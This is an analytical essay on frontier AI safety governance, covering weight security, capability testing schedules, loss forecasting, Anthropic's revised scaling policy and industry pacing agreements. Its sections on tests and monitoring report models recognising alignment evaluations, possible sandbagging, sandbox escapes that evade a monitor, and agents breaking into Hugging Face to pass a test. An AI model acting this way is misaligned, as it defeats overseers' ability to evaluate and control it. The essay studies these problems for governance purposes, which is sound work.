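The earlier calculation treated all thieves alike. Suppose instead that criminals have a 1% chance of stealing the model and, if they succeed, a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, while a hostile state has a 40% chance of stealing it and then a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a catastrophe still counts as 1,000 units of harm, criminals contribute 5 units of expected harm and the state contributes 4. Adding the earlier 5 units for misuse after release and 1 for the model acting by itself gives a total of 15. This is less than the 25 units of benefit assumed before, so training the model would be worthwhile even though a state may well steal it.

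If the chance that the state causes a catastrophe is 10%, the state's share rises to 40 units and the total to 51, so training is no longer worthwhile. Training breaks even when that chance is 3.5%. The argument for possession can therefore hold even when the risk of state theft is high, but only if the state is unlikely to cause a catastrophe with the stolen weights.

How much security a model's weights need depends on the model's abilities. A model that helps novices make a known biological weapon would be of little use to a state that already employs experts, although the state might pass the model on or lose control of it. Level 3 security could be enough for such a model. RAND thought in 2024 that companies could adopt its most urgent recommendations within a year, but two leading developers reportedly had not fully reached Level 3 by late 2026. That is a reason to delay training until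 they do.

A state has the laboratories, chips and staff to use a model that designs new weapons or automates AI research, so it could gain much more from stealing one. The argument for possession currently fails for these models because the protection it relies on does not exist. Applied consistently, the argument would forbid a developer from training them until its security reached at least Level 4. Anthropic avoided that result by turning its requirement into a recommendation. Competition may justify this change, which leaves the weights no better protected.

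Anthropic has since accepted a milder form of the same duty. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, in November 2026 the company postponed pretraining its next model until January, partly to protect its technology from theft, and Amodei wrote that it would wait longer if "not satisfied" with its progress. The company is using the time to build restricted computing clusters and fix known weaknesses. Karnofsky estimates that waiting until states could not steal the weights might take years.

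## Whether dangerous capabilities can be detected before training ends

A company can secure its weights or pause a training run in time only if it notices that the model has become dangerous. Supporters of release obligations argue that developers cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it, so the obligations should apply only after that measurement. Critics reply that a model may cross a capability threshold weeks before anyone tests it. Both positions depend on how often developers test and how far they can trust the results.

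### How often developers test

OpenAI's 2023 beta framework set the shortest interval. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes the company's promise to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during a training run. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, required a test after every fourfold increase, even mid-run. It also required a test every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a model without much extra compute.

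Both companies later loosened these rules. Under version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic would "routinely" make a preliminary check, and would do a full assessment if effective compute had grown fourfold or six months had passed since the last one. Under version 3, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how a new model changes the risk if the model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report. The company therefore has to judge a model's capabilities before it knows whether this requirement applies.

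OpenAI now relies on automated tests that it can run often, with occasional expert studies to check that those tests measure the right things. Of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, all except those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI addressed when to test.

Suppose a run ends at 16 units of effective compute and the model crosses a danger threshold at 5. The table shows when the developer would find out.

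| When the developer tests | Finds the crossing at | Units spent above the threshold | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each fourfold increase (1, 4, 16) | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| At each doubling (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) | 8 | 3 | 19% |
| At each doubling, with results 2 units late | 10 | 5 | 31% |

Testing at each doubling works much better here, but partly by luck. If the model had crossed the threshold at 9 units, the developer would not have detected it until the end under either schedule. The last doubling always takes up half the run, so in a 16-week run at one unit a week, the developer would test four times in the first eight weeks and then not again until the run was over. Tests at fixed times would help to fill this longest gap, which comes when the model is strongest.

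A developer can also act on a warning sign that appears before the threshold. If the sign appears at a quarter of the threshold's effective compute, here 1.25 units, a developer that tests only at each fourfold increase will still see it at 4 units, one unit before the model becomes dangerous. The gap between the sign and the threshold has to be at least as large as the interval between tests. But the developer has to forecast which sign will appear that early.

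An unfinished model is also hard to test because it may not yet have had the reinforcement learning that teaches it to use its knowledge. It can therefore fail a test that the finished model would pass. Testers can partly correct for this by giving each checkpoint some extra training and good tools. Seven of the twelve policies METR compared included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in this way.

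### Forecasting what a run will produce

If developers could predict a model's abilities before training it, they would not need to detect during training that it had crossed a dangerous capability threshold. OpenAI's 2023 framework included forecasting to give the company "lead times on safety and security measures". Under a template policy from METR, developers would use scaling laws to estimate how much training computation would take a model past capability thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could use the same laws to predict roughly how big an advance a new run would bring, as long as progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs.

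Scaling laws predict a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports this loss, as log-perplexity, for the company's models on OpenAI's own code. The model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99, which in the usual units means that it gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

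In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the score fell roughly seven times as fast after February 2026 (about 0.156 a year) as it had from 2022 until then (about 0.022 a year).

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when scores reach 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. A developer that tests every six months would have seen the score fall by 0.011 between tests at the old rate, but would now see it fall by 0.078, almost as much as the difference between the first ChatGPT model and GPT-4.

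It is less clear that the new rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. According to the commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve results from how OpenAI measured it. The commentary describes this as possible but unlikely.

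If gw is right, forecasters shouldn't extend the steep line far into the future. But anyone who extended the old line at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong whatever the cause, and outsiders had little way of knowing how much unused research OpenAI had accumulated.

A developer can roughly forecast its next model's loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text, but even a perfect forecast would not show whether the model will have dangerous abilities, such as hacking into a bank. Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and says of the next abilities that "we may not be testing for them today".

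### When training begins and ends

Forecasts from pretraining are also limited because much of the recent progress came after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared several OpenAI models' loss with their scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
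|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan (2026) still considers loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, because it can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

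A duty to assess a model "before training" made more sense when a developer trained a model once and then sold it. Developers now put the same base model through several rounds of reinforcement learning, and in 2025 OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it could improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of computation and each of four later rounds takes 15. The total is only 160, so a rule that required a test each time computation doubled would not require one here, even if the model improved as much as OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and o3. Effective compute is meant to adjust for better methods, but a developer would have to decide how much weight to give each unit of computation used for reinforcement learning.

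Training compute is also becoming a poor guide to which developers need to act. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models above that threshold.

A model can also become more capable after training ends if its developer gives it better software for using tools or lets it work longer on each problem. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, made heavier use of reinforcement learning and let models do more computation per answer. Progress on the fourth did not speed up, possibly because models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether the same model had crossed a threshold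 because one gave it better tools.

Anthropic's 2023 policy avoided part of this problem by defining "scaling" as any broad increase in a system's abilities, whether from more computation or better algorithms. A duty based on that definition covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It is harder to enforce than one based on computation alone, because an inspector can count chips but would have to understand the research to recognise a better algorithm.

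Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that developers could turn existing base models into AI researchers better than any human through post-training alone. If so, a duty that applied only before pretraining would already be too late.

They also warn that a limit on loss could make later progress more sudden. Developers would keep finding better training methods that they were forbidden to use, and could apply them all at once when the limit ended. If gw's explanation is correct, something like this has already happened at OpenAI by accident. A developer could also cheat the limit, for example with a model that never produced the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

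### Tests that models outgrow

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test required a model to take over a fictional company's research network, which had no planted weaknesses. AISI spent five months building the test, and an OpenAI model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

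Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Because the results went from complete failure to complete success between one model and the next, a developer relying on this test would have had no warning of approaching danger.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or a larger budget might have produced stronger results. But the network had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test is better evidence of a large increase in ability than of what the models could do to a real company.

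Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, testers can no longer tell how capable it is. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If a framework had set a threshold at 20 hours, testers could not have told whether the model had crossed it.

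Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real research. A developer that took benchmark scores literally might pause a training run over an ability the model lacked in practice. The gap between benchmarks and real work matters less for some dangers, such as breaking into a server, which is close to a clear-cut task because the attacker knows at once whether it has worked.

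### Models that suspect a test

Alignment tests face a different problem, which is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test and then behave differently in deployment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in pre-release testing, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A test could become much less informative if a misaligned model can recognise it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is misaligned. Its test exposes a misaligned model 80% of the time, and a well-aligned model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2%. Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The test then exposes it only about 3% of the time, and the chance of misalignment after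 a pass is 9.7%, almost the same as before the test.

This is the worst case. AISI's figure counts how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it was sure of this or acted on it. But the problem already makes good results hard to interpret. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, improve with the size of its recent models, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that the larger models' greater awareness of being tested complicates the comparison.

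Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), METR researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Developers can remove such clues, but Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of tests as pretraining improves.

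Tests of ability are less affected when a model suspects it is being tested. A model usually has no reason to fail a hacking test, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an effort to pass one. The result becomes unreliable only if the model underperforms on purpose, which OpenAI lists as a danger it is still learning to test for.

Developers also look for warning signs in the reasoning a model writes down, but this method is becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models it tested managed only 6-minute problems.

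In another AISI experiment, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of tests, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all tests. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

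Better monitors may make up for some of this. OpenAI now uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces, so they do not depend on what the model writes. Kaplan thinks developers can keep catching particular kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if monitoring models improve along with the models they monitor.

### Behaviour that appears only in long use

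Some failures are too rare for a test to reveal. Suppose a model does something dangerous about once in every 10,000 hours of work. A test lasting 1,000 hours has a 10% chance of showing it. If 100 employees each use the model for eight hours a day, they will pass 10,000 hours within 13 working days and will almost certainly have seen the failure after 60.

Other failures, including some of those seen in OpenAI's long-running model, may appear only during a long task. A thousand one-hour tests may never show what a model does in the fortieth hour of a task, when it has lost track of its first instructions. Developers can run longer tests, but a test of a month-long task takes a month, and by then the next model may be in training.

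### Which duties these limits weaken

Widely spaced tests mainly weaken the conditional pause, because a developer cannot stop at a threshold it hasn't noticed the model crossing. A developer can still meet a release obligation after late detection if it tests the finished model before selling it. Poor forecasts hardly affect a review of a finished model, but they most weaken duties that begin before a training run, such as the advance planning that Campos and colleagues recommend, because the developer may prepare for the wrong dangers.

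Training has no clear boundary, which causes problems for both training-focused and deployment-focused commitments. A developer can avoid a commitment that applies to new training runs by improving an old model in small steps. A release review goes out of date if the developer later gives the approved model new tools or more reinforcement learning. Both kinds of commitment therefore need to apply again after a large enough change.

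Tests that become too easy for models, or that models can recognise as tests, also weaken both deployment-focused and training-focused commitments, but they weaken deployment-focused ones more. A developer that cannot tell what a model in training would do can still isolate it, because isolation does not depend on knowing the model's aims. A model on sale has to reach customers' files and websites to be useful, so its developer relies much more on alignment tests being right. Rare failures also make a final review before release less convincing. They strengthen the case for a period of limited internal use, which neither kind of commitment necessarily requires.

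A framework depends less on exact measurement if its obligations begin when the developer can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, rather than when it confirms one. OpenAI tightened security around Astra on this basis in August. Some harmless models will also face restrictions under this approach, and the developer still has to test early enough to discover that it can no longer rule out the ability.

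## Whether one developer can stop training while others continue

A developer that detects a dangerous ability in time may still keep training because its competitors will. Release safeguards raise this problem much less. A filter that blocks questions about viruses uses some computing power and annoys some customers, but it doesn't make the developer fall behind its rivals. A developer that pauses training falls behind for as long as the pause lasts, and may lose customers, investors and researchers to companies that kept training.

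### Two developers and one choice

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause a dangerous training run until its safeguards are ready. The numbers are invented. Leading alone is worth 10 units to a company, being level with its rival is worth 5, and falling behind is worth 0. Each run that goes ahead without safeguards causes 3 units of expected harm for each company, since both would suffer in a catastrophe. A's result comes first in each cell.

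| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | −3, 7 |
| A continues | 7, −3 | −1, −1 |

Companies A and B both do better if both pause than if both continue. But A gains 2 units by continuing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so without an agreement that each can trust, both continue. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had cooperated.

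Suppose a company that pauses training loses 5 units of competitive position and avoids 3 units of harm to itself. A release safeguard might lose it half a unit of position and prevent 2 units of harm, so the company would adopt the safeguard whatever its rival did. This difference may be one reason developers promise more about release than about training.

The result also depends on how much harm the companies expect. A company that expected 6 units of harm from its own run would pause alone. A company that thought the runs harmless would expect 5 units from either a joint pause or a race, so it would have no reason to negotiate. Karnofsky thinks some developers close to the frontier resemble the second company and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

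### When a lone pause lowers the risk

In the table, when one company pauses alone, the harm falls from 6 units to 3, even though that company is worse off. A company's reluctance to pause therefore doesn't show that pausing would be bad for everyone else.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim in version 3 of its policy, which is that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is true only if the pause makes the rivals' models more dangerous by a large enough amount:

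*change in total risk = increase in the rivals' risk − risk of the run that the developer skips*

Suppose a careful developer's training run adds 1 unit of risk and a careless rival's adds 5. If the careful developer pauses, the rival has less safety research to copy and less pressure to match its standards. If the rival's risk then rises to 7, total risk rises from 6 to 7, but if it rises only to 5.5, the total falls to 5.5. Pausing alone lowers total risk when it removes more risk than the rival adds in response, so the argument against it is weakest for the developer with the most dangerous model, the one that most needs to pause.

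Sometimes a pause only changes which developer leads. If a rival is about to publish the weights of an equally dangerous model, pausing avoids little risk. The effect of a pause also depends on its length and the developer's lead. A developer that is three months ahead can pause for six weeks, delay the arrival of a dangerous ability by six weeks and still be first. If it pauses for six months, it delays the ability by only three months, because the rival gets there first. A pause by a developer in second place doesn't delay the first arrival at all.

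### Earlier clauses about competitors

Developers reserved the right to respond to their rivals well before 2026. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a bad actor scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe soon, when AI could help stop it.

Version 2, from October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little risk by doing so. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

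OpenAI added a similar clause in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and relaxing the requirements must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

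OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's because OpenAI can invoke it only after a rival has acted, while Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI's clause is easier to apply to released models than to training, since OpenAI can test a rival's product but cannot see what the rival is training. Neither clause allowed a developer to continue without the required safeguards if it reached a threshold with no rival close behind.

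### Anthropic's version 3

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic previously started from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar protections. It now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic dropped language implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. It also stopped defining future AI Safety Levels, although it had never said in detail what the levels above ASL-3 would require. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with the references to cyber operations. Anthropic did not explain these removals. It also dropped its promise to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had reduced the risks from AI that could do the work of a junior researcher.

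The existing protections stayed in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither customers nor thieves become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
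| AI helps expert teams make much worse ones | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with Level 4 security |
| AI with wide access sabotages its developer's work | Report on the models' abilities, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not do this |
| AI automates or greatly speeds up research | Work on security, central records of AI development, alignment tests and outside review | Reach Level 4 security and prevent misuse even by the company's own chief executive |

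Anthropic also introduced two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals, such as using AI to search the records of all critical development work for signs of sabotage or theft. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress and try not to weaken goals simply because it has failed to meet them.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must produce a Risk Report assessing the overall danger from its public models and from any internal model that poses significant additional risk. If Anthropic considers the industry's risk high and goes ahead partly because others are doing so, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in the report and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If competitors' actions are a major part of its reasoning, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that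 appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk.

An appendix about competitors still contains some promises to delay training. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will delay development until its own protections are as good. If a single competitor finds a better and affordable safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development.

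The first promise suits a developer pausing alone, since a developer can slow the frontier only while it is ahead. But applying the promise requires evidence about rivals' secret models, which companies rarely have. Neither promise to delay applies when some rivals are close and some are careless, which describes the industry in 2026 fairly well.

In April, Anthropic changed the threshold for automated research in version 3.1 of its policy. The threshold is now crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is close to the second condition, though Anthropic compares progress with what it would expect without AI's help. Crossing the threshold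 now leads mainly to more security work and closer reporting, whereas the old policy could have required a pause.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's announcement gave three reasons: the evidence of danger was ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

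Anthropic's evidence on biological risk was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, the company has more powerful models.

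Karnofsky thinks this grey zone could last a long time, and that a company that paused during it would appear to be raising a false alarm, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He adds that a company is more persuasive when it calls for a slowdown while leading than after it has fallen behind.

Karnofsky's other main reason is that the old policy made it harder to be honest inside the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a very costly pause with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be good enough. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make an unreasonable judgement, but he thought it would grow as the models improved. Giving the decision to an outside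 evaluator would also have reduced the pressure, while keeping the required pause.

Karnofsky also thinks demanding commitments work only when a company can meet them. The ASL-3 standard for blocking misuse was difficult but achievable, and teams across Anthropic worked together to meet it, including some that would otherwise have neglected the problem. The higher security standards seemed so far out of reach that staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive. He has not ruled out a unilateral pause in the future, but doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions for one in advance.

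### A promise that many people took as binding

Critics mostly accepted that Anthropic could not keep its old promise, but objected that it had benefited from making one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces his account and argues that such assurances helped Anthropic win support from people who worried about an AI race.

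Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had publicly insisted that the policy made the conditions for a pause very clear. After the change, he defended his statement by saying that it described what the conditions were and had never meant that Anthropic could not change them. This is consistent with the text, since every version allowed revisions. But a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little protection in the one situation where they need it.

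Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company responsible for breaking its promise, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to keep future ones.

The critics also complained that Anthropic had given up influence over its rivals. Its first policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within months. If the company best known for safety treats pausing alone as unrealistic, others can cite it when they weaken their own promises. The commentary also points out that version 2 let Anthropic relax its safeguards only after a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas version 3 lets Anthropic relax them even if it is the first to reach the threshold.

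Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, viewed the policy negatively at first but more favourably as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception for competitors, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its additional risk was small even when it was not.

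They were still concerned that dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A public report admitting such a risk would cause less alarm than a pause. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. They suggested commitments that it could easily have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys its most capable models. And if the real obstacle is collective action, they argued, Anthropic should press much harder for regulation. Amodei's November outline of a law partly answers that criticism.

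### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September, less than seven months after the change, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

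Amodei saw little point in the pause proposed in 2023. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, so the extra time would have been of little use. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If a slowdown gave them another year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, he believes they could greatly reduce the danger.

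Amodei distinguished "pacing" from a halt, and his plan closely follows the logic of collective action. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting embedded evaluators. Limiting the speed of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. This is some evidence for what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing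 down, so companies could copy it without falling far behind their competitors.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". At the end of September, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements.

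### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz reports that neither a security incident nor a credible suspicion of one caused the delay. According to Mathur, Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

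Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. It is about 12% to 23% of the six-to-twelve-month gap he sees between American and Chinese models.

Anthropic kept competing during the delay. Scripps News reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models but had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Staff could also improve existing models through reinforcement learning, which a delay in pretraining doesn't prevent.

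Rivals also kept releasing models. OpenAI released Astra in early September and had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. No other developer is known to have postponed pretraining in response to Anthropic's announcement, although a few days is too short a time to judge. The delay also does not reduce the danger at other companies. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

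### What the voluntary pauses prove

Anthropic's delay, like OpenAI's pauses, is evidence that a frontier developer can interrupt training for weeks without an agreement and remain a leading company. The claim that even a short unilateral pause would ruin a developer was wrong.

Karnofsky made the narrower prediction that a safety framework would not cause a frontier company to stop or slow down significantly, and the record is mostly consistent with that. Anthropic delayed its run after dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI's pauses were at least partly a response to a break-in. Both companies needed the time to repair their own security, which would have been worth doing for commercial reasons as well.

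A commitment matters when a company would prefer to continue, and these companies chose to stop, so their pauses don't show that commitments were unnecessary. If a six-week delay sets a company back 1 unit of position and prevents 2 units of harm, the company will accept it voluntarily. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would accept a year-long pause, which might set it back all 5 units.

A voluntary pause is also a poor way to persuade rivals to stop. They can't plan to match it because they don't know in advance when it will begin or how long it will last. A company that announced "we will stop at this threshold if you will" would give its rivals an offer they could accept. Version 3 contains a roughly similar promise, but it takes effect only after all competitors have put strong protections in place.

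thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the broader assurance that Amodei gave in November, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Amodei did not explain how the company would recognise that it had reached this point. The old thresholds were an attempt to answer that question, and Anthropic found them too ambiguous to use.

### How to detect cheating

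In the table, a company that breaks a joint pause gets 7 units instead of 5, a gain of 2. For the pause to hold, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must be greater than 2. Inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations if the penalty were 4 units, but only more than a tenth if it were 20.

Amodei relies mainly on evaluators inside the companies, who could see what a company is training and how fast its models are improving. That might work among American developers, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to give foreign evaluators the same access. Proposals for an international halt therefore usually depend on computing hardware.

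Inspectors would first have to find out how many advanced chips exist and where they are, using records from the few companies that make them, and then what the chips are doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange data over very fast connections, whereas a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips, or install sealed devices that record the traffic and repeat a sample of the calculations to check the operator's account. Reinforcement learning is harder to identify because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which can look like ordinary use.

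A small error in the chip count could matter. If a country hid 1% of its million advanced chips, the 10,000 hidden chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month and a run of 10²⁶ in about ten months, using the earlier figures for a data-centre chip. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than that. A run of 10²⁷ would take the hidden chips more than eight years. Inspectors could therefore detect violations of a limit on giant runs much more reliably than violations of a strict cap.

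The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses two arms treaties to make a similar point. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei compares a limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but no instrument outside a data centre can measure how fast an AI company is improving its models. This objection applies much less to a halt on large training runs, which leave physical traces, than to a limit on the speed of improvement.

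### Antitrust law and regulatory capture

American companies face a legal obstacle even if they can verify an agreement. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm considers the National Cooperative Research and Production Act's protection for joint research only partial. Companies would also risk private lawsuits and claims that their directors had neglected their duties to shareholders.

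Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss limits. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Even with a waiver, any company could refuse to join.

A law that applies to every frontier developer would avoid both problems, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement among themselves. It could also impose the penalties that a voluntary agreement lacks. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing".

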